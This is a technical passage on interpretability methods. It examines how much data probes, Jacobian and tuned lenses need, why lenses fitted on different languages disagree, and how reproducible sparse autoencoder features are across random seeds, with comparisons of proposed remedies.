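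A probe that has made half its improvement after 7 examples is very unlikely to have settled on a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Checkervarty also computed a mean-difference direction for each of the four kinds of high-stakes conversation. These directions were nearly perpendicular, yet a direction from one kind separated the classes in another with an AUROC of 0.95. Some of the angle between them may be due to sampling error, because each kind supplied only a fraction of the 600 conversations. For a monitor, agreement between readouts is therefore a more useful test than the cosine between weights.

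## How much data lenses need

Lenses, like probes, can give useful output long before their parameters settle. The Jacobian lens, the best-documented case, can find concepts in a model's middle layers after only 10 prompts, when its matrices have ten times the sampling error they would have after 1,000. The choice of text can matter more than the amount. A lens fitted on English text and one fitted on Chinese text often give different top tokens for the same activation, and tripling the number of texts hardly changes this.

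### How the Jacobian lens averages

Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and let h(final, t′) be the final-layer vector at position t′. The lens for layer ℓ is the matrix

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

where E averages over source positions t, over target positions t′ that are the same as t or later, and over prompts. To read an activation h, the researcher computes

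lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation step, W is its unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities.

By default, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes its lens from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, taken from text similar to pretraining data. It averages first over the positions within each sequence and then over sequences. Each sequence contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, but they all come from the same text, so the resampling unit is the sequence, and n in the 1/√n law is 1,000 rather than eight million.

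The derivatives come from backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. One backward pass starts from a single coordinate of the final vector and gives one row of each earlier layer's matrix. With 4,096 coordinates, each prompt requires 4,096 of these row computations. This is a lot of compute per prompt, but even one prompt gives a complete, though noisy, estimate of every matrix.

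Several settings change the population target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens to the readout. Using 128-token sequences also leaves out any effect that an activation has further ahead than that, however many sequences are used.

Gurnee and colleagues tried medians and outlier filters to deal with heavy tails. One filter drops positions where the residual-stream vector is unusually long for its prompt. Another drops a prompt if the norm of its matrix is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average. The plain mean did slightly better than the alternatives at finding concepts.

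A filter based on standard deviations removes little in small samples, because an extreme prompt also inflates the standard deviation. Among n prompts, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean. For 10 prompts this limit is 2.85, so a filter set at three standard deviations never removes anything.

Large derivatives may also contain much of the signal. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives. The resulting lens found more intermediate concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B. Any such selection changes the quantity being estimated as well as the noise, so both halves of a split-half test need the same selection rule.

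### What 10 prompts are enough for

Gurnee and colleagues fitted the lens to Sonnet 4.5 using between 1 and 1,000 prompts. They tested each version on six sets of prompts in which the model has to infer a concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the next token. In one example, it has to infer Mars to answer "red". A concept counts as found at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. The score combines the results for a range of k, and would be 1 if the concept always came first.

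With 10 prompts, the lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts improved it modestly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which reproduced that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, also reports that the lens seems to work well with 10 prompts of 128 tokens.

Such a noisy matrix can still give good readouts because its error adds little noise to each score. Suppose the true matrix is the identity in 4,096 dimensions, and the sampling error is as large as the matrix itself and spread evenly over all the entries. Two such lenses would have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other. For an activation and a token direction of length 1, the true score is their cosine, and the error adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016.

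In a vocabulary of 100,000 unrelated tokens, the highest chance score would be about 0.07 without the error and 0.10 with it. A concept with a true score of 0.2 would rank first in both lenses. One with a true score of 0.08 would usually rank first without the error, but with it, some unrelated tokens would usually score higher. Real sampling errors are concentrated in fewer directions, so they will affect some readouts more than this example suggests and others less. A few prompts may therefore be enough to find the strongest concept in an activation but not to rank the weaker ones.

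The scoring rule also gives credit for any concept that shows up in at least one layer, so a lens could score well while its matrices for the early layers were still mostly noise.

The amount of data needed also depends on the readout being tested. When Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicts the model's next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* uses a similar test and finds that the Jacobian lens recovers the model's top next token less often than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. A lens can thus need very few prompts to win on one measure and still lose on another. (Whether either measure captures what the researcher wants to read is a question of validity.)

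### Convergence on GPT-2 medium

A good concept score doesn't show how much the matrices would change on new prompts. A 2026 engineering analysis measured that change for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. The prompts were 128-token Wikipedia passages, and the analysis left out the first 16 positions of each, which often have unusual activations.

The relative error fell as 1/√n, as expected for an average, and was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Since the number of prompts needed grows with the square of the error, layer 4 needs about 16 times as many prompts for the same precision. If 100 prompts are enough at layer 20, layer 4 needs about 1,600, more than the default.

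Early layers also take more computing time per prompt, because backpropagation has to pass through every later layer first. On the graphics card used in the analysis, one backward pass took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 milliseconds for each layer it crossed. By that formula, the backward passes for one prompt take about 24 seconds if they run down to layer 4 and 5 seconds if they stop at layer 20. Including the extra prompts it needs, layer 4 takes about 70 times as much computing time as layer 20 to reach the same precision. Someone who needs only the middle layers can save most of this time by stopping the backward pass there.

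Part of the fourfold difference between layers may come from the identity component of each matrix, which is fixed and so lowers the relative error. Matrices for late layers are closer to the identity because fewer steps remain to change the vector. Subtracting the identity from each matrix and comparing the layers again would show how much of the difference remains.

The engineering analysis also raises the possibility that lenses at early layers stop improving because a single matrix can't represent so many nonlinear steps. This would limit how well the lens predicts the model's output, but the difference between two half-fits would keep falling as 1/√n.

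#### Where the figure of 100 prompts comes from

According to the analysis, saturation occurred at about 100 prompts, because the error curve had fallen below a noise floor by then. The floor was the difference between two lenses fitted on disjoint sets of prompts, which is a sound measure of sampling error.

The curve also needs a reference, and the write-up mentions a "reference lens" without giving its size or the prompts it was fitted on. The reference must have been more precise than a lens fitted on half the prompts. A curve measured against the opposite half would approach the floor from above and never cross it, because a lens fitted on part of one half is, on average, further from the other half than the complete half-fit is. The most natural candidate is the final lens, fitted on all the prompts. In that case the curve crosses the floor at a fifth of the prompts however noisy the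 lens is, so a crossing at 100 prompts would show only that the run used 500.

The analysis presents its result as agreeing with a claim by Anthropic that 100 prompts is the saturation point. But in describing their sweep, Gurnee and colleagues say that 10 prompts are enough to beat the other lenses and that the later gains are modest. The figure of 100 probably comes from the documentation for *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies their paper, which describes quality as saturating quickly and about 100 prompts as "usable". That is reasonable practical advice about readouts, but it does not mean the matrix stops changing. Under the 1/√n law, going from 100 prompts to 1,000 still removes 68% of the sampling error.

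Researchers can measure that error with almost no extra computation. The same documentation describes how to save time by fitting lenses on disjoint slices of the corpus in parallel and merging them afterwards. Comparing the lenses before merging them gives a split-half test.

On GPT-2 medium, the raw lens predicted the next token less well than the logit lens. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the raw lens improved its predictions, and at layer 12 it scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. Researchers should run the split-half test without this correction, because adding the same matrix to the lenses from both halves makes them look more alike without making either one more precise.

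### Lenses for images

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, use a related lens to measure how different two images look to a person. They compute matrices J of the derivatives of a vision model's output with respect to an early layer that has 384 coordinates. They average JᵀJ rather than J, so that positive and negative effects can't cancel, and keep the 64 directions to which the output is most sensitive. The lens is the subspace spanned by these directions, and they compare two lenses by the average squared cosine of the angles between them. Identical subspaces score 1, and random ones score 0.17 on average.

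Their standard fit uses 100 images. Lenses fitted on fewer images overlapped with it as follows:

| Images | Overlap with the 100-image lens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.877 |
| 25 | 0.916 |
| 50 (two disjoint halves, two seeds each) | 0.935 to 0.963 |

The 100-image lens includes the images in every subset, so these figures are not split-half agreements. For averages, the squared distance between two halves is four times the squared distance between one half and the full fit. If roughly the same holds for these subspaces, the missing overlap could grow from 0.037–0.065 to 0.15–0.26. The two halves might then overlap by only 0.74 to 0.85, which would still be far above chance. The factor is smaller than four if the halves and the full fit also used different random draws, as the second seed suggests.

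Those draws come from a shortcut. Instead of computing every derivative, Saini and colleagues pick random directions in the output and backpropagate from them, using eight directions for each of four crops per image. The expected squared error of the matrix then has two parts:

V₁/n + V₂/(nP)

Part of the error comes from the choice of n crops, and part comes from using only P random directions for each crop. Saini and colleagues estimate that the choice of crops contributes an error of about 14% of the matrix's norm and that the random directions contribute at most about 20%. When they drew new crops and directions, the matrix changed by only 8.4%. Using more directions on the same crops reduces the second source of error, so disagreement between halves does not always require more data.

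The final measurement, the correlation with human judgements, was much more stable than the subspace. It changed by no more than 0.0004 when either half of the 100 images was used instead of the full set. Changing the target from the model's final output to the next layer's output reduced the overlap to 0.510, a much larger effect than halving the number of images.

Huang and Wang fitted lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text, on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. For each lens, they compared the arrangement of token directions at every pair of layers and plotted the similarities as a heat map. The broad division between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and the map for 100 prompts closely resembled the one for 1,000.

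This is good evidence for the overall pattern across layers, but weak evidence about the matrices themselves. The comparison is by eye, and each map compares layers within one fit. The matrices for neighbouring layers are fitted on the same prompts and share most of their derivatives, so their errors are similar. Two layers can look alike in every map even if both matrices would change considerably with new prompts.

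### Fitting on another language

All these checks keep the source of the data fixed. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, tested what happens when it changes. They fitted Jacobian lenses to Ministral-3-8B on web text in English and in Chinese, with two disjoint sets of 100 texts for each language. They then applied all four lenses to the same activations from 80 prompts and recorded how often the top tokens differed:

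| Layer | English and Chinese (two pairs) | Two English fits | Two Chinese fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100%, 100% | 8% | 10% |
| 26 | 85%, 85% | 1% | 6% |
| 28 | 66%, 70% | 1% | 2% |
| 31 | 64%, 65% | 4% | 5% |

In the split-half test of readouts (last two columns), 100 texts are enough for a fairly stable top token, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement between languages. More text in each language would not make the lenses agree, because each language's lens would converge to a different result.

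He and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3.5-9B. With 100 texts per language, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer. They had no same-language refits for this model, but they tried 300 texts, which should reduce the sampling error by 42%. The lenses still disagreed on 54% to 79% of prompts. English and German lenses also disagreed, on 27% to 87% of prompts with 300 texts, so the cause is not just the difference in script.

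In many of the disagreements, the lenses choose different words for the same idea. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. To measure how common this was, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix to get features shared by related tokens, then found the feature that contributed most to each lens's top score. When the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, this feature was the same in 60% to 61% of cases on Ministral and 44% on Qwen. The other disagreements are harder to explain as translations.

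A likely explanation is that the lens reflects what an activation tends to do in the text used for fitting. In Chinese text, strengthening the idea of London mostly makes Chinese words more likely, so the average derivative points towards those words. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens, although the activations were identical. Gurnee and colleagues took the English words their lens produced on a Chinese prompt as a sign that the model was working in English, and this result weakens that inference.

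A lens fitted on a mixture of languages still depends on which languages are in it. If the mixture has equal numbers of English and Chinese texts, all the same length, the lens is exactly the average of the two single-language lenses. As with text that drifts over time, comparing lenses fitted on random halves of the mixture would hide the difference, but fitting one lens per language would reveal it.

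### Why another study found little effect

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, appear to have found the opposite. They used a Jacobian lens to score how much a model's internal representation of a fact changes when the question is rephrased, reformatted, put in another context or translated. When they changed the corpus used to fit the lens, the new scores had rank correlations of 0.964 to 0.990 with the old ones.

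Both results can be true because the score never uses the lens to choose a token. Shi and colleagues multiply the activations by the lens matrix and average the results for each kind of rewording. They then remove any shift, rotation or rescaling that affects all facts alike. The score depends on how far a fact remains from its original position, relative to the typical distance between different facts of the same type.

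Fact scores from two versions of a lens can have a perfect rank correlation even when the two versions give completely different top tokens. Suppose a new corpus rotated all of a lens's outputs in the same way. Every distance would stay the same, so every fact would keep its score. But the top tokens could all change, because the unembedding matrix would not rotate with the outputs. Real changes of corpus do not produce pure rotations.

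The score also averages over many layers, and a rank correlation falls only if the facts change order. If facts differ a lot in stability, a moderate change to the lens mostly preserves that order. The choice of corpora also matters, since two collections of English text probably have closer targets than an English collection and a Chinese one.

The lens does affect the score. When Shi and colleagues replaced it with the raw activations or their principal components, the rank correlation fell to between 0.373 and 0.780. Their result therefore supports using a lens from one corpus to rank facts by stability, but it doesn't show that the words on the lens's list would stay the same.

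### The tuned lens

Much less is known about how much data the tuned lens needs. Belrose and colleagues used about 65.5 million training tokens, 512 times the 128,000 used for a default Jacobian lens. That was enough to train a useful lens, but it doesn't establish the minimum needed.

The tuned lens probably needs more text than the Jacobian lens, which gets a full matrix of derivatives from a single prompt. The tuned lens learns only from examples that pair an intermediate vector with the prediction it should lead to, and each token supplies one example. Ten prompts of 128 tokens provide 1,280 examples, too few to determine a matrix that acts on 4,096 coordinates. In the directions those examples don't cover, the lens keeps its starting value, the identity.

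Ordinary linear regression gives a rough idea of the scale. With d input coordinates and n independent examples, the sampling error of the weights increases the squared prediction error by a fraction of about

d/(n − d)

when the inputs follow a bell curve. For 4,096 coordinates, 12,800 examples give an increase of 47%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 414,000. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real number would be higher. The tuned lens also minimises a different loss and starts from the identity, so this is only an order of magnitude. Still, 65.5 million tokens is about 160 times that figure, which suggests that Belrose and colleagues had data to spare.

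The amount of data a lens needs probably varies by layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and that removing the learned offset made its readouts almost the same as the logit lens's. An offset has only 4,096 numbers, so it should need much less data than a matrix with nearly 17 million. But the offset is the same for every activation, so two half-fits could agree on nearly all their top tokens in these layers while revealing little about the input. Comparing the readouts with the offsets removed would be a more demanding test.

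He and colleagues also fitted a relative of the tuned lens by ridge regression, using 100 texts per language. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese versions gave different top tokens on 91%, 94%, 78% and 24% of prompts at the four layers tested. Without a second fit in each language, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the languages and how much from the small sample. By the regression estimate above, 100 texts of 128 tokens would leave considerable sampling error in a matrix of this size, although the ridge penalty would reduce it.

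One direct test is to train pairs of tuned lenses on disjoint sets of documents, at several corpus sizes. Every lens should get the same number of training steps and the same learning-rate schedule, with the smaller corpora repeated as needed. Otherwise the lenses trained on less text would also have less time to move away from the identity, and two of them could agree just because both were still close to it.

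## Sparse dictionaries and the random seed

Two sparse dictionaries trained on the same text can contain different features if their random seeds differ. Researchers have found that from under 2% to over 80% of features reappear with a new seed. Part of that range reflects real differences between dictionaries, which depend on the model and the settings, and part comes from using different rules to decide whether two features match.

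### Matching features

A dictionary's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match features between two dictionaries before comparing them. They start with the cosine matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the cosine between the directions of feature i in dictionary A and feature j in dictionary B. Two dictionaries with 16,384 features each give 268 million cosines.

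There are two ways to match features using this matrix. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature of A the most similar feature of B, even if another feature of A has the same match. One-to-one matching uses every feature of B once and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently.

Suppose A has separate features for cats, kittens and tax law, while B has one feature for all cats, one for commas and one for tax law:

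| | B: all cats | B: commas | B: tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cats | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A: kittens | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A: tax law | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A's cats and kittens features with B's cat feature. With a threshold of 0.7, all three features of A have a match, and the average cosine is 0.90. One-to-one matching can use B's cat feature only once. The matching with the highest total cosine (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 2.15) pairs kittens with commas, so only two of the three features have a match and the average is 0.72. Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on which dictionary you start from. If you start from B, only two features have a match, because nothing in A resembles the comma feature.

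Nearest-neighbour matching suits questions about a single feature, such as whether it also appears in another run. One-to-one matching is better for testing whether two dictionaries contain the same set of features. In large dictionaries the choice rarely matters. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matched features with both rules, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the two sets of matched features.

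Other choices matter more, such as whether to match features on their decoder directions alone or also on their encoder directions, which determine when a feature activates. Paulo and Belrose require both to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports results under both this strict rule and a looser one, for dictionaries trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the strict rule.

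Some studies also take the absolute value of the cosine, which lets a direction match its exact opposite. But feature activations in a sparse autoencoder are normally zero or positive, so opposite directions are different features that respond to different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs.

### How similar is similar enough

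The usual threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length, so matched directions can differ considerably. The threshold is still far above chance in a typical activation space. With 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.14.

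Researchers can measure the chance level directly. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve differential equations, matches two random dictionaries of the same size. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) instead randomly rotates one of two real dictionaries. The rotation preserves the angles between features, and therefore any tight clusters, but destroys the correspondence with the other dictionary. No match with a rotated dictionary reached 0.7.

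The baseline matters most in small experiments. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated artificial activations from 16 known features in eight dimensions. They matched the learned features one-to-one with the true ones and measured the absolute cosine between each pair. The average was 0.97 for dictionaries with the TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest feature activations, and 0.63 for dictionaries with a standard penalty on total activation. But in eight dimensions, the nearest of 16 random directions to a true feature has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with it. One-to-one matching would lower that baseline somewhat, but 0.63 is still little evidence that the standard dictionaries found the true features.

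Song and colleagues also tested whether similar directions have similar meanings. They generated explanations for the features in two dictionaries trained on a language model, and a second model rated the similarity of each matched pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. A threshold of 0.7 therefore seems reasonable for deciding whether two features have roughly the same meaning.

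Any fixed threshold can make small changes look like disagreements. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) used artificial data with known features and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction was close enough to it. Across three seeds, 55% of the features were recovered with some seeds but not others. Yet the average cosine between the true features and their closest dictionary directions changed by at most 0.0054.

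An average can hide changes in individual features, because gains for some can cancel losses for others. An average cosine of 0.5 could mean that half the features are identical and the rest unrelated, or that every feature is 60 degrees from its match. A histogram of the matched cosines distinguishes these cases.

### From two seeds to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both used the output of the model's sixth MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random initial weights differed. The matched cosines formed a high cluster and a low cluster. By the strict rule, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, the figure was 30%.

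Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, for a total of nine seeds. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight, so features must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The share found in only one dictionary fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

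Features found in only one run can still be meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it activates. Its partner in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary would probably have missed this feature.

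Larger dictionaries and those with a larger k shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds, while longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty (on total activation) agreed more than TopK dictionaries. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2, found that dictionaries trained from different seeds shared over 90% of their features.

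### Reappearance rates over 96 dictionaries

The share of matched features gives one number for a whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues instead calculated a reappearance rate for each feature, the fraction of other dictionaries that contain a match for it. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, using the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one dictionary, they searched each of the other 95 for a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own.

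On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% must have reappeared in about 60% on average. The 75% average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues do not require the encoder directions to match. The two studies also differ in the model, the position in the network and the dictionary size.

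A rate estimated from only a few seeds is imprecise. A feature with a true rate of 80% has a 64% chance of matching in both other dictionaries of a three-seed study, so it would usually look stable. If a feature has no match in 20 other dictionaries, we can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below 14%.

Unstable features activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling more than meaning. Among features with good explanations, "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

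To measure each group's contribution, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either N random stable features or 4N random unstable ones from the reconstruction. The fourfold difference more than makes up for the unstable features' lower frequency, since 4 × 0.18% is 0.72%. Even so, removing the unstable features barely reduced the share of variance that the dictionary explained, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with these reconstructions, the effect on its next-token predictions followed the same pattern. However, these measures are averages over ordinary text, so removing a feature that is crucial for a rare kind of input would hardly change them.

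#### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspaces these features span are much more reproducible. They calculated the main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary and measured how well these directions capture the unstable features of another. The first dictionary's directions did almost as well as the second dictionary's own main directions.

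Some of this overlap would occur by chance because the subspaces are large. The unstable features have an effective dimension of 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768 (59% to 65%), compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the squared length of a typical vector. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to identify one dictionary's unstable features from their directions. It worked almost as well on the other dictionaries, so unstable features do seem to occupy similar regions each time.

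### More training and denser features

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

In November 2026, Lim and colleagues published a similar sweep for Pythia-70M, from 50 million to a billion tokens, with three seeds for each of three values of k. They call a feature stable if it has a match in both other dictionaries. For k = 64 and k = 128, the share of stable features rose along an S-shaped curve to 64% and 56%, respectively. For k = 256, it stayed near zero and ended at 3.4%.

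Many features in the k = 256 dictionaries never activated, but this explains only part of the gap, because only about 16% of those that did activate were stable. Another possible cause is that k = 256 is half the number of dimensions in this model's residual stream. If two different sets of k features could produce the same activation, an autoencoder could use either set, so the data would not determine which features are present. Ruling this out requires every group of 2k feature directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible if 2k exceeds the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, k = 256 is at the limit, where even a little noise can make very different sets of features fit about equally well.

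In both sweeps, as in the tuned lens's training, steps and tokens increased together. Runs with different seeds also used the same data order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes features easier to match across runs. Neither study measures sampling error, which requires training with each seed on each half of the data separately.

#### Predicting stability from one run

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features are stable from a single run. Their classifier uses six statistics, including how often and how strongly a feature activates and how crowded its neighbourhood is, measured as the average cosine between the feature and the ten most similar features in the same dictionary. For k = 64, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone and 0.816 for crowding alone. They excluded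 features that matched in only one of the other two dictionaries, which makes the task easier.

The classifier transferred well to larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance at first, because one of the statistics has a much wider range there. Rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads raised the AUROC to 0.772. The classifier transferred less well between stages of training. A classifier fitted at 50 million tokens reached an AUROC of only 0.697 at a billion.

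Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable across seeds. They had expected the opposite, because each seed could divide up a crowded region differently. Matched features also activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Crowding therefore seems to indicate features that each seed finds again, rather than features that match only because the other dictionary is likely to have some direction nearby.

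### Why seeds disagree

Because the loss is non-convex, training from different seeds can end at different solutions, and how much they differ depends on the loss. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) compared three losses on GPT-2 small. Dictionaries trained to reconstruct one layer's activations learned similar features from different seeds. Dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's final predictions did not, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same predictions. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers' activations made the features similar across seeds again.

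Disagreement can also arise when several features lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. Different directions can span the same space, as the axes and diagonals of a plane do, and the loss may barely differ between them. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, using 80 unrestricted features and 20 that all lay in a single plane. The unrestricted features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared at a rate of about 0.25. The plane itself was more reproducible than chance. A shared subspace is therefore enough to produce the pattern seen in GPT-2, but the experiment doesn't show that it causes every unstable feature there.

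Agreement between runs also depends on the size of the dictionary. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, the data had 80 true features and the dictionary had room for 160. The true features had an average cosine of 0.95 with their closest matches in the dictionary, but the average between dictionaries from two runs was only 0.77. With surplus features, different runs can represent the same concept with different features. When the dictionary had room for only 80 of 800 true features, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60, because it was too small to represent them all.

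Song and colleagues simulated topics with different frequencies and found that the number of features per topic grew roughly as frequency to the power 1.4, so a topic twice as common gets about 2.6 times as many features. A dictionary trained on real text may therefore have more features than it needs for common topics and too few for rare ones.

Rare features were also the least consistent in Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M:

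| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

More data gives a dictionary more examples of a rare feature but doesn't increase its capacity to represent that feature. It also doesn't favour one basis of a subspace over another if the loss is the same for all of them. The difference between two dictionaries can therefore level off above zero (the term G in the convergence formula). Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone predicts stability poorly, which also suggests that rarity is only part of the explanation.

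### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to change how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of autoencoder on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
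|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 dictionaries are the most stable, but they need 91 active features to explain slightly less variance than TopK explains with 32. JumpReLU is a better compromise because it explains as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and has a third as many unstable features, though it uses 13 more active features per token.

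Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about L1. On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries agreed more than standard ones, which had many rarely active features that matched poorly. The studies used different models and measures, and Song and colleagues tuned each type for the highest agreement. The advantage of an L1 penalty may therefore depend on the model and tuning.

#### Penalising large weights

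Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. Among live features (those whose weights had not collapsed), the share that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. In the dictionaries with k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

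The baseline was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 without the penalty, compared with about 50% with it. Lim and colleagues reached 64% on the same model and layer with an ordinary TopK dictionary half the size, even though they required a match in both other seeds.

Steering with individual features succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But this comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 penalised features because they had no valid explanation. If these all counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Training an ordinary dictionary with about 1,700 features would test this.

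#### Building features from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, limit where the features can point. They first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and record the centre of each. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

where C contains the cluster centres, each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small correction. Every feature is therefore close to a weighted average of real activations. On the vision model DINOv2, the average matched cosine between seeds rose from 0.542 for TopK to 0.927, while the variance explained hardly changed (89.5% and 89.3%).

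Part of this gain may come from removing randomness from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, the cluster centres are fixed and W starts as the identity matrix, so feature 1 begins at the first centre in every run. If all runs used the same centres, the seed had little influence on the initial dictionary. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection in which every dictionary started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably helped another study match features between layers. A stricter test of archetypal dictionaries would recompute the clusters for each run, preferably on separate data.

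The method may not carry over to language models either. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstructions.

#### Pooling stable features

Another approach is to train several dictionaries and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and selected the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. They used these to initialise a new dictionary, which they trained on about 2 million more tokens. Even with a modest number of source dictionaries, the new dictionary had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary TopK dictionary and explained nearly as much variance.

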